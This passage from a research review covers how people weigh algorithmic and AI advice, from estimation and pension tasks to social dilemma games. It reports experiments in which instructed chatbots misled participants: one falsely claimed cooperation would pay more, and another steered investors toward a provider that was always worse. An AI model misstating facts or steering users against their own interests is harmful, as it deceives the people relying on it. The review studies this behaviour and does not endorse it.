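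Appreciation here means only that people discounted the algorithm less than they discounted other people. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm used the estimates of 314 people. Averaging that many guesses removes nearly all the random error, so participants should have almost completely replaced their own guess with the algorithm's. Instead, they gave it a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the single person. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) likewise report that other people's opinions receive about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them.

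The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was a person's own estimate, as in the airline experiment, although 66% still chose the model. Professional experience also weakened it. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants the same four tasks, which included forecasting whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and with "algorithmic" advice they were less accurate than the online participants. The professionals were also older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men, so the two groups differed in more than expertise.

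When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed Logg and colleagues' data with their two-step model, they found that the label affected whether people adopted or declined the advice, but not how far people moved toward it when they compromised. The professionals, too, were more likely to adopt advice completely if it came from an algorithm. The label may therefore matter in dilemmas with only two options, where people can only adopt or decline the advice.

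Three crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues, with 1,500 participants in total, tested whether task difficulty affects how much people rely on algorithmic advice. In the first, participants gave advice about 0.11 more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. In the second, where each participant received both human and algorithmic advice, the label made a reliable difference only for pictures that were hard to count. Across all three experiments, the label's effect was 0.035 to 0.038 larger for difficult pictures, a small but consistent increase.

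In their third experiment, half of the recommendations were bad advice that doubled the true number. Participants gave the bad advice less weight, by 0.11 if it supposedly came from a crowd and by a little over 0.14 if it supposedly came from an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues' work would suggest such an extra penalty for the algorithm, but it was too small to cancel the algorithm's overall advantage.

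In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller looked for the penalty over a longer period. Their 87 participants forecast river levels for ten rounds and learned the true level after each one. The first piece of advice was so wrong that participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, and all the later advice was good. Trust in the algorithm did not fall more sharply than trust in the human expert. Over the following rounds, participants increased their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's. The mean weight was 0.40 for the algorithm's advice and 0.31 for the expert's. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty.

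### Attempts to reconcile the findings

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because they make different comparisons. A person who prefers their own estimate to an algorithm's might reject another person's estimate even more readily, and a person who abandons an algorithm after it makes a mistake might have trusted it before. Several reviews have tried to explain the remaining differences.

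In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin, Zhou and colleagues propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task calls for personal treatment. They tested this on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise.

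*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results on consumers, finds an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. It attributes much of this resistance to context and research methods, and concludes that attitudes are changing quickly. Only 67 of the results concern behaviour and the rest concern what people think or intend, so the average is weak evidence about whether people would act on an AI's advice.

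Logg and Schlund (2024) offer a simpler explanation, which is that hypothetical judgements differ from real ones. People may say they would prefer a human adviser when they imagine the choice, but rely more on the algorithm when they have an actual number to estimate. Researchers' wrong prediction of the matchmaking result fits this explanation, since they too were imagining how people would react.

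Other evidence fits this explanation less well. If imagined choices produced the aversion, appreciation should be stronger in studies of behaviour than in studies of attitudes, but Qin and colleagues found the opposite. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of another meta-analysis, separates bystanders who rate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. Neither distinction is quite the same as Logg and Schlund's, because a participant can also merely imagine having to decide, so the question is still open.

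Qin and colleagues' two conditions suggest some caution in applying these results to social dilemmas. Many people would accept that a computer is better at counting a crowd, but they may be less sure that it is better at judging what they owe their flatmates, and they may think the answer depends on personal circumstances. However, designers seem able to reduce aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways of reducing it and found an average effect of 0.23.

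### A language model's advice on pensions

Most of these experiments used simple forecasts with an "algorithm" label. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used real output from language models and a decision without a single correct answer. The 400 participants were employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions depend on how they invest the money. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI's recommended division and could then revise their own. Participants received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won based on a computer simulation of the chosen portfolio's performance, so both risk and return affected what they earned.

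Choi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of two recommendations. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, allocated 60% of the money to high-risk products, while the conservative one, from GPT-4o, allocated 20%. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI but not which model produced it.

Participants who received the aggressive advice ended up with 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products than those who received the conservative advice, about a third of the 40-point difference between the recommendations. Across all eleven products, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%). Because participants were randomly assigned to a recommendation, this figure measures the causal effect of the advice, but it doesn't show that the advice was good. The aggressive recommendation led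 people to take more risk for a higher expected return, without a detectable change in expected return per unit of risk.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolio, and 95% of those who did moved in its direction. The experiment had no group that could revise without seeing a recommendation, so some participants might have made changes anyway. Participants even moved slightly closer to the recommendation they had not seen, because the two recommendations had much in common. Choi and colleagues calculated the weight of advice using only the part of each revision that pointed towards the recommendation. The average weight was 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 among all participants.

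The figure of 0.41 is close to Bailey and colleagues' average of 0.39, which came mostly from human advice on different tasks. Choi and colleagues had no group with a human adviser, so their result cannot show whether people trust a language model more or less than they trust a person. It does suggest that people treat its advice much like other advice, moving partway toward it but keeping much of their own plan. They may do so largely out of habit. Choi and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's and barely adjusted the weights according to whether they or the algorithm had better information.

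Some participants were overconfident here too. In a survey after the task, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3% of participants. Those who wrongly believed it moved 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26% for the rest. Because the survey came after the decision, some of them may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

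Half of the participants also saw an explanation of the recommendation. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, an explanation should help. The share of the recommended difference that carried over was 41% with an explanation and 32% without, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fairly large one. The explanations were brief and generic, whereas a chatbot can answer a person's particular objections.

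### From estimates to dilemmas

In estimation tasks, Bailey and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain matters than on factual ones. When the description of the adviser gave no clue about quality, people moved 55% of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain matters and 35% on factual ones. This finding may not extend to social dilemmas, even though nobody can be proved right in those either. The uncertain matters included forecasts of coffee sales and ratings of doctors, where another person's opinion is still useful evidence, and that may not be true of a choice between one's own payoff and the group's.

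Following good advice in a social dilemma may also leave a person with less money. In the four-player public goods game, each contributed token pays 0.4 coins to every member. A player who planned to contribute 8 tokens, heard a recommendation of 20 and gave it a weight of 0.41 would contribute about 13. If the others do not change their contributions, those 5 extra tokens leave the player 3 coins poorer. If all four players respond in the same way, each ends up 3 coins richer. In an estimation task, by contrast, a participant who moves towards good advice becomes more accurate whatever anyone else does.

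Moving partway toward advice can lose a player coins even when nobody has a reason to free-ride. In the weakest-link game, if all four players are putting in 10 hours and an adviser recommends 20, a player who moves to 14 alone loses 4 coins and helps nobody. If all four move to 14, each gains 2.4 coins. Moving partway toward a second opinion makes sense when estimating a date, but in this game its value depends on whether the others move too.

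The adviser's motives also matter more in a social dilemma than in an estimation task. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice looks irrational only because researchers take a narrow view of the problem. Participants in these experiments would earn more by trusting their advisers, but they bring habits from a world in which trusting the wrong person can do them serious harm. If people discount advice partly to avoid being exploited, then in a dilemma they may discount advice to contribute more heavily than advice to keep the money. Contributing benefits others at the player's expense, which gives the player more reason to suspect the adviser's motives.

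## Games with human or printed advice

Economists gave players advice in laboratory games long before chatbots existed. They passed on written messages from earlier players or displayed a recommendation on a screen. Their results show how far people follow advice about cooperation when no AI is involved, which provides a baseline for judging AI advice.

### Advice from earlier players

Schotter and Sopher (2000), in *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games*, had successive "generations" of two players play a game. Each player played once, then wrote advice for the player who would take their place. Players also earned half of their successor's payoff, which gave them a reason to advise well.

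The game was the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. If both choose option 1, the first player gets 150 points and the second gets 50. If both choose option 2, the first gets 50 and the second gets 150. If their choices differ, neither gets any points. Each player saw only their own predecessor's advice but knew that the other player had also received advice.

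Players coordinated more than half the time when they saw both the advice and a record of all earlier results, but less than a third of the time when they saw only the record. Removing most of the record but keeping the advice made little difference. If both players had randomised as game theory predicts for this game, they would have matched 37.5% of the time, so the record alone was no help. However, each condition was a single chain, so one pair's choices could influence dozens of later pairs. Following the advice also required no sacrifice, because even the player who does worse in a match earns 50 points, while both get nothing if they fail to match.

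*Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice* (Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra, 2006) applied the same method to a social dilemma. Groups of five students in New Zealand, the United States and India played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each student had 10 tokens per round, and each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member. The players then left advice for the next group.

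Some players read only a private message from their own predecessor. In the "public" groups, all five players read the same sheet with all five messages. In the "common knowledge" groups, the experimenter also read the sheet aloud, so that everyone knew that everyone else had heard it. The players contributed these shares of their tokens:

| | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
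| No advice | 63.3% | 35.5% | 50.4% |
| Private advice | 67.8% | 24.1% | 47.8% |
| Public advice | 64.5% | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| Common knowledge | 75% | 46.1% | 64.4% |

Only the common-knowledge groups differed reliably from the groups without advice. The low figure for public advice comes from just two chains, of three and four generations, in which low contributions and discouraging advice may have reinforced each other. By the third generation, players in these chains recommended a first contribution of 3.4 tokens on average, compared with 9.3 in the common-knowledge chains.

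Players knew who would read their message, which probably affected what they wrote. One typical piece of advice was to start with 10 tokens, watch the others, and keep most of the tokens by the end. That tip is useful to one player but loses its value once the whole group hears it. In the common-knowledge groups, close to 60% of players recommended contributing everything, and one warned that "once one person starts cheating, it all breaks down".

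### Reading the advice aloud

To separate the content of the advice from its delivery, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave 40 new students the same five messages, which recommended an average first contribution of 7.6 tokens. Half of the groups only read the messages, and the other half also heard the experimenter read them aloud. Contributions averaged 64.5% in the groups that heard the messages and 51.5% in the groups that only read them, almost the same as the 50.4% that earlier groups contributed without any advice. The written advice, though mostly encouraging, may therefore have had no effect unless the experimenter also read it aloud.

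This result is less certain than its reported significance level (p = 0.0015) suggests. Each condition had only four groups, and a comparison of eight group averages could not produce a value that low. The test must have treated people or rounds within the same group as independent, although members of a group respond to one another. The experimenter's voice may also have made the advice sound like an official request. If an AI assistant sent the same message to each flatmate separately, they would not hear the advice together, and it would not have the same official tone.

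Players' beliefs about what others will contribute also seem to matter. Chaudhuri and colleagues paid players to predict the group's first-round contributions, both before and after they saw the advice. The later predictions correlated with what players then gave, at 0.72 in the common-knowledge groups and about 0.55 in the others. Roughly half of the players contributed within one token of the average they expected, as conditional cooperators do.

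It is harder to tell whether the advice persuaded anyone to make a sacrifice. A player who contributes early in a ten-round game may gain from it later, if the others respond by contributing more. Contributing is plainly a loss only in the last round. In that round, 30% of the common-knowledge players still gave all 10 tokens, compared with a little over 5% of players without advice. But once Chaudhuri and colleagues accounted for contributions in the previous round, the amount recommended no longer predicted last-round contributions. The advice may have raised contributions early on, and the players' experience of one another may then have kept them cooperating.

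Advice can also have more influence when someone selects which messages advisers can pass on. In a public goods experiment reported in *Breeding Cooperation* (2010), later players saw only the cooperative messages from earlier ones. Contributions rose, and advice between generations was at least as effective as communication among the players themselves. A later version, *Breeding Cooperation* (2015), adds that players who received cooperative advice also talked to each other more cooperatively. Advice from a chatbot trained to encourage cooperation is more like these filtered messages than the free-form ones in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiment.

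### Suggested contributions

Charities often suggest how much to give. Croson and Marks (2001), in *The Effect of Recommended Contributions in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, tested such suggestions in a threshold game, where the group gets the public good only if total contributions are high enough. The suggestions made groups significantly more likely to provide the good efficiently when members valued it differently, but the effect was less clear when everyone valued it equally. Marks, Schansberg and Croson (1999), in *Using suggested contributions in fundraising for public good*, had found suggestions ineffective when members valued the good equally.

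An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose a shared washing machine costs 60 euros and is worth 25 euros to each of four flatmates. Paying 15 euros each is the obvious split, so they don't need an adviser. If the machine is instead worth 40, 30, 20 and 10 euros to them, an equal split would leave the last flatmate worse off, and the group needs another way to divide the cost, which a suggestion gives them.

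People can have a selfish reason to follow a suggestion of this kind. If the others pay exactly their suggested shares, a flatmate who pays nothing loses the machine. In a linear public goods game, by contrast, a free-rider still benefits from everyone else's contributions. The threshold experiments therefore show that advice can help people agree on who pays what, but they are weak evidence that it can overcome the temptation to free-ride.

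### Recommended play

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, directly tested the obedience condition, under which no player gains by departing from a recommendation while the others follow theirs. They had 192 people play chicken for 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. Each player got 7 points if both yielded and nothing if both stood firm. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. The experimenters announced how often the computer would recommend each pair of actions, but each player saw only their own recommendation before choosing.

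The recommendations came in four versions. The "good" version recommended three outcomes equally often: both players yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. The "Nash" version always told exactly one player to yield. The "bad" version sometimes told both to stand firm, but it still met the obedience condition. The "very good" version told both to yield 80% of the time. It would have given the highest payoff if both players followed it, but it failed the condition because a player told to yield could gain by standing firm.

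| Version | Points each if both obey | Followed | Followed in last five rounds | Expected if players ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 76% | 53% |
| Nash | 6 | 67% | 70% | 50% |
| Bad | 4.8 | 54% | 53% | 48% |
| Very good | 6.8 | 60% | 51% | 58% |

Players followed recommendations well above chance only when the recommendations met the condition and paid better than playing without them. One referee suggested that the pattern could also arise because the odds were easier to work out in the good and Nash versions. The last column assumes that players who ignore the advice yield 60% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium.

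The very good version comes closest to recommending a sacrifice. If the other player follows the advice, a player told to yield can expect about 6.6 points from yielding and 8 from standing firm, while mutual yielding gives the pair the highest total. Players told to yield did so 61% of the time, compared with about 59% in rounds without recommendations. But because so many players ignored the advice, yielding and standing firm earned players about the same number of points in practice. Players may have been unwilling to make the sacrifice, or they may have expected others to ignore the advice.

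Everyone in this experiment heard the instructions, including the odds of each recommendation, so common knowledge of a cooperative plan was not enough. Players in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiment responded much more strongly, but they stayed with the same group for ten rounds and heard reasons as well as numbers. Either difference could explain the stronger response, and no experiment covered here tests them separately.

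Doubt about the other player can weaken even advice that meets the obedience condition. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) privately recommended actions in another version of chicken. Duffy and Feltovich report that players complied roughly 80% of the time. They complied more when they faced robots that always followed recommendations, including when another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma concluded that players disobeyed because they were uncertain what others would do, not because they cared about others' payoffs. The game's payoffs left little margin for such doubt, since by the published figures a player told to yield expected 21 points from either action if the other obeyed.

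In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) varied whether players could always infer the other player's recommendation from their own. Players complied 78% of the time when they could and 72% when they sometimes could not, a difference too small to be statistically reliable overall. The difference was clear only for players told to yield, who complied 88% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. These players also had more to lose by disobeying when they knew the other player had been told to stand firm.

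### Advice that favours the other player

Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested whether people follow advice that benefits them less than someone else. The 288 participants, in Istanbul, played in pairs, and each player chose A or B. If the two chose differently, the one who chose A got the larger payoff and the one who chose B got the smaller. If they chose the same option, both got nothing. A computer told one player to choose A and the other to choose B, and both knew this.

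The table shows how often players followed each recommendation when the computer gave it automatically. Effects are relative to the same players' choices in rounds without recommendations.

| Payoffs for A and B | Followed "A" | Effect of "A" | Followed "B" | Effect of "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 91% | 15 points | 58% | 34 points |
| 10 and 1 | 87% | 7 points | 47% | 27 points |
| 13 and 1 | 92% | 10 points | 41% | 22 points |
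| 10 and 4 | 94% | 26 points | 67% | 36 points |
| 10 and 7 | 92% | 33 points | 84% | 43 points |
| 13 and 7 | 87% | 25 points | 79% | 40 points |

Players' choices matched the favourable recommendation more often in every game, but the unfavourable one changed more choices, because most players chose A even without advice. Among players who would otherwise have chosen differently from the recommendation, the favourable one changed the choices of at least as large a share in every game, and a clearly larger share in four of the six. So people were somewhat more open to advice that favoured them, but the difference was much smaller than the match rates suggest.

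Anbarcı and colleagues explain the resistance to "B" by a dislike of falling behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, *a* is the weight a player puts on being behind. If *a* is more than 1/12, a player who expects the other to obey would rather both get nothing than get 1 while the other gets 13. With payoffs of 10 and 7, *a* would have to be more than 7/3. Ordinary gambling could also explain part of the result, because 8% of the favoured players in the 13-and-1 game disobeyed, enough to make disobeying "B" slightly more profitable on average than following it.

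Gambling explains less in rounds where one of the players had requested the recommendation. In the 10-and-1 game, 98% of favoured players obeyed in these rounds, so unfavoured players earned almost 1 lira on average by following "B" and less than 0.2 by disobeying it. Even so, only half of them followed it. Across the games, people generally complied more with requested recommendations than with automatic ones, but the requests always came last in the session, when players had more experience. The player who made the request was no more likely to comply than the other player.

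### Advisers with known motives

Players in these experiments had little reason to question the adviser's motives. A predecessor earned half of the successor's payoff, and a computer drew its recommendations at random with announced odds. Players could not ask either one questions or get a revised argument by objecting. But someone who asks a chatbot about the cleaning rota can reply that the others never do their share, and the advice may change in response. That person also may not know whether the advice favors them, the household or the company that made the chatbot.

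People are not especially good at judging which cooperative advice others will follow. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, asked participants to design recommendations for robots that cared only about their own payoffs. Participants earned money only if the robots followed every recommendation, and they had five attempts at each game. In the battle of the sexes, 79% found the best scheme, which picks at random between the two ways of coordinating. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% found the best scheme. Such robots will follow only a recommendation to defect, but many participants still gave too much weight to mutual cooperation on their last attempt.

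## One-shot games with a chatbot adviser

Unlike a printed recommendation, a chatbot can answer a player's questions and argue for its advice. Aharon and colleagues tested how such conversations affect play in a prisoner's dilemma. They recruited 500 US residents online and gave 400 of them four minutes with GPT-4o before each played once against another person. The other 100 played without a chatbot. The chatbot promoted cooperation to some participants and defection to others, which let the researchers compare group-serving and self-serving advice with the same baseline. All but 8 of the 400 used the chatbot, and the median conversation had four messages.

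Everyone with a chatbot knew that the other player had the same one. In the "aware" groups, participants also knew which option it promoted, and knew that the other player knew this too. In the "unaware" groups, the bias stayed hidden. After choosing, participants reported whether they expected the other player to cooperate. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they responded as follows:

| Chatbot promoted | Bias hidden | Bias known |
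|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Expected more cooperation, but did not detectably cooperate more | Expected more cooperation and cooperated more |
| Defection | Expected less cooperation and cooperated less | Expected less cooperation and cooperated less |

Aharon and colleagues correctly predicted the results for the hidden bias, except that they also expected cooperation to rise. They wrongly predicted that a chatbot with a known bias would change nothing.

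In the hidden-bias column, people seem to accept self-serving advice more readily, but the evidence is thin. With 100 people in each group and about half of them cooperating, a standard test detects a true difference of 20 percentage points about 80% of the time, but misses a difference of 10 points about 70% of the time. The hypotheses also compare each chatbot group only with the baseline, so they don't test whether the fall in cooperation is larger than the rise. A fall of 15 points would pass the test and a rise of 12 would not, although the two are nearly equal.

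The baseline group also went straight from the instructions to the choice, while the others spent four more minutes on the game. If thinking longer about a prisoner's dilemma makes people defect more, the extra time would hide part of the effect of cooperative advice and exaggerate the effect of advice to defect. A neutral chatbot that only answered questions about the rules would have controlled for this. The comparison between the two kinds of chatbot avoids this problem because both groups had the same time to think.

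### Why players might have followed the chatbot

One explanation is that the advice changed what participants expected the other player to do. A participant who heard "cooperate" could guess that the other player's chatbot was recommending the same thing, even without knowing about the instruction behind the advice. That would give a conditional cooperator a reason to cooperate, just as hearing "defect" would give them a reason to defect. Consistent with this, expectations moved in the direction of the advice in all four groups.

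Participants reported their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choice. Someone who has just defected may prefer to think that the other player did too. Such adjustment can't easily explain the results for the group with hidden cooperative advice, whose members expected more cooperation but didn't detectably cooperate more themselves. Their expectations may have risen too little to make many of them prefer to cooperate.

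Alternatively, people may want someone else to settle the matter. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people did not follow moral advice more readily when it came with reasons, whether the advice was attributed to a chatbot or to a moral adviser. They infer that advice gives people an easy way to escape a moral dilemma.

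If Krügel and colleagues are right, knowing about the bias should matter little, because people who want an escape don't need a trustworthy adviser. This fits the results for participants who knew about the bias. But a wish to be told what to do should make advice to cooperate and advice to defect about equally effective, so it does not explain why only advice to defect had a detectable effect when the bias was hidden. The inference is also indirect, since reasons may have made no difference because participants could already think of the obvious ones. Krügel and colleagues also studied moral judgments, which people can change without losing money, while a player who follows advice to cooperate gives up 10 to 20 pence.

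The third explanation is that some players misunderstood the payoffs, since the cooperative chatbot falsely claimed that its option could earn them more. Aharon and colleagues showed similar conversations in a January 2024 plan of the experiment, which used the older GPT-3.5 and slightly different payoffs. Both chatbots gave the right figures when asked what an option would pay, but the cooperative one still said that its option "can lead to higher earnings for you".

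A participant who checks the payoff table will find that the argument for defecting is sound and the cooperative chatbot's argument is not. Hidden advice to defect could therefore have a larger effect even if nobody preferred self-serving advice as such. Some people may cooperate without advice because they have not noticed that defecting always pays more. If they defect after the chatbot points this out, it would be wrong to count them as having found an excuse.

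Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for the aware groups. Participants who knew that the chatbot was pushing cooperation had good reason to check its claims, yet they cooperated more than people without a chatbot. Beliefs about the other player seem to explain this best. A comprehension question after the chat would show how many participants had accepted the false claim. A group whose opponents had no chatbot would show how much of the effect depends on expecting the other player to hear the same advice.

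### When players know that the adviser is biased

Aharon and colleagues' disclosure warned participants about the chatbot and also told them what the other player was hearing. Sharing that information resembles the public goods game in which Chaudhuri and colleagues had an experimenter read advice aloud, which raised contributions when printed sheets alone did not. A participant could distrust the chatbot completely and still expect the disclosure to make the other player more cooperative. Participants may also have taken the disclosure as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

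The January plan would have separated these effects a little better. Participants who knew about the bias would also have known that the other player did not, so they would have had no common announcement to coordinate on. They could still have expected the chatbot to sway the other player.

An investment experiment avoids the problem because the investor has no opponent who hears the same advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants set up a savings plan and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged a lower commission on each payment, and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For any given payment, one provider was better regardless of how the market moved, but participants could not easily see which.

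A saver choosing between providers has to do more arithmetic than a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who only has to compare two pairs of numbers. Suppose provider A takes 1 euro from each payment and 10% of the final value, while provider B takes 4 euros and 8%. Ignoring growth, a payment of 100 euros leaves 99 × 0.90 = 89.1 euros with A and 96 × 0.92 = 88.3 euros with B, so A is better. A payment of 200 euros leaves 179.1 euros with A and 180.3 euros with B, so B is better.

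Greubel and colleagues instructed a GPT-5 mini chatbot to promote one provider, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of participants who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. So a chatbot can persuade many people to choose an option that leaves them worse off in every possible case, at least when the comparison is hard. Misunderstanding is therefore a plausible explanation for cooperation after a chatbot's advice.

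In another group, participants learned that their bank provided the chatbot and had a financial interest in their decision. A second participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider. This chatbot had about the same influence as the neutral one, which had no such beneficiary, so investors' choice of the worse fund does not seem to depend on kindness to the person playing the bank. Greubel and colleagues also cite work by Salvi and colleagues (2026), in which chatbots persuaded people to choose sponsored products and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

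These results make the finding that surprised Aharon and colleagues less unexpected. People who are warned to check the advice still have to do the checking themselves, and someone who can't work out which fund is cheaper may decide that a biased answer is better than none. That reason for following the advice is weaker in the prisoner's dilemma, where the numbers are simple. But players still have to guess what the other person will do, and a chatbot that talks to both of them is relevant to that guess, whatever its goal.

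Greubel and colleagues also paid human advisers a commission for steering investors to a particular provider. The humans had some influence, but less than the chatbot. With the bank's chatbot, the share of correct choices was 9.9 percentage points higher than with human advisers when both promoted the better provider, and 13.6 percentage points lower when both promoted the worse one. Human advisers who reported working as financial advisers had more influence than the others, but still less than the chatbot.

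### Human and AI advice on how to play

*Chatbot or Humanaut* suggests the opposite about human advice. In the experiment, Babin and Chauhan first had people play a stag hunt, a public goods game and a dictator game without advice, then write at least three sentences of advice on each game for a future player. The researchers generated the AI advice with chatbots. Each token was worth one US cent, and participants received their earnings from one of the three games.

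Only the public goods game is a social dilemma in the strict sense. Two players each hold 100 tokens, and whatever they contribute grows by half before they share it equally. Each contributed token returns 0.75 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.25. If both players contribute everything, each ends up with 150. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends up with 75 and the other with 175.

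Later participants got advice in one of three ways. One group chose between a human and a chatbot adviser. Another could buy up to three pieces of advice from either source, at 5 tokens for one, 9 for two and 12 for three. A third group received advice from a source the computer picked at random, then earned a small bonus for guessing whether a human or an AI had written it.

In the published abstract, Babin and Chauhan (2026) report that both kinds of advice increased prosocial behaviour. Players preferred human advice, were more willing to pay for it, and behaved more prosocially when they received it. According to the abstract, advice raised the probability of choosing the option best for both players in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to the public good by 19%, and giving in the dictator game by 8%.

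The sentence begins with human advice and then attributes the increases to "advice", so the figures could compare human advice with AI advice or with no advice. It would be wrong to read any of the three figures as the effect of an AI adviser. It is also unclear whether they are relative changes or percentage points. If dictators otherwise give 30 of their 100 tokens, an increase of 8% could mean 2.4 more tokens or 8 more.

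The comparison between human and chatbot advice also cannot show that people trust human advice more because it is human, since the texts differed as well as the source. Babin and Chauhan describe the human advice as more specific, intuitive and concerned with norms, and the AI advice as guided reasoning about risk and strategy. The AI texts mostly list considerations on both sides. The public goods text contains a recommendation to contribute for the greater good, a warning about free-riders and the line "Don't be afraid to defect". The dictator text has one paragraph on being generous, one on being selfish and one on finding a middle ground.

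Some of the AI advice was also poor. It calls equal contributions to the public good a Nash equilibrium, although a player who cares only about money does best by contributing nothing. It also suggests starting with a moderate contribution as a signal to the other player, even though the game has only one round. A clear sentence from a person who had just played might well persuade people more than several paragraphs of this advice, even if they didn't know who wrote either.

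The group with a random source comes closest to a fair test, because its members could not select their adviser. But they had to guess the source, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of the texts. Players in the group that chose a source knew where the advice came from, but people who prefer human advice may be more cooperative to begin with. Neither group received the same words under two labels, as Logg and colleagues' participants did when they estimated weights and song rankings. Babin and Chauhan seem to have become more careful about causation. In the abstract of their 2024 draft, they wrote that the source of advice affects behaviour, while in the journal abstract they wrote only that it is related to behaviour.

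### A conversation without an assigned direction

The advantage of human advice did not reappear in a later experiment with live conversations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. As in a dictator game, donating is generous but doesn't change the total amount of money.

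On average, people donated £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a human and £30.4 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. Based on the reported test, the effect of talking to the chatbot could plausibly be anything from a £10 reduction to a £1 increase. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a chatbot makes people more generous, and a moderate reduction remains quite possible.

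Participants nevertheless rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so people can evidently be impressed with an adviser without changing what they donate. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from humans, and was far more likely to give reasons for its recommendation. Only 64% of those who talked to a human believed they had, but donations showed the same pattern when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did.

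Maier and colleagues described the decision to the chatbot without favouring either side and told it to stay on topic. When they asked the model directly, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it named an amount in conversation, it recommended £36.7 on average, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the views of the person it was talking to.

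An adviser that adapts in this way might encourage generous people to give and reassure the others about keeping the money. Both groups could change their plans while the average stayed the same. Participants with an adviser stated a figure before the conversation, and this accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in their final donations, so sizeable changes in both directions were still possible. Having to state a figure may also have made people reluctant to change it. The null result therefore doesn't contradict Aharon and colleagues, who instructed their chatbots to push everyone the same way.

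Kosch, Fernandes and colleagues studied unequal access to AI help in a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. The help did not significantly change overall cooperation. Here too, an average across players with AI help cannot show how they would have responded to a firm recommendation in one direction.

### Testing selfish and generous advice together

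Few one-shot experiments assign people to receive selfish advice, generous advice or none. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) did so in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, where people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset programme. GPT-4 wrote some of the advice and humans wrote the rest. Only 60 people made this choice, about 12 in each of five groups, because the main aim was to study how observers would punish the choices. With groups this small, even a difference of 35 percentage points could easily be chance.

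A much larger trial uses the dictator game. DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom (2026), in *Decision making following advice from humans and AI*, registered a plan for 1,200 people, in five groups of 240, to divide $10 with a recipient. One group receives no advice. In the other four, a human or an AI advises people either to keep $8 and give $2 or to split the money equally. The researchers planned to finish collecting data on 13 November 2026, and their registry entry, last updated in August, contains no results.

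The design will give the first sizeable comparison of selfish and fair AI advice about sharing money, but the results will need careful interpretation. Dictators typically give about 30%, so the average person without advice should keep about $7. Following the fair recommendation would mean keeping $2 less, while following the selfish one would mean keeping only $1 more. If people moved 40% of the way towards either recommendation, fair advice would change the average by $0.80 and selfish advice by $0.40. If individual choices also varied about as much, relative to the sum at stake, as the donations in Maier and colleagues' experiment, a standard test would nearly always detect the effect of fair advice but miss the effect of selfish advice more than half the time. People would then appear to follow only fair advice, even though this example assumes they are equally open to both.

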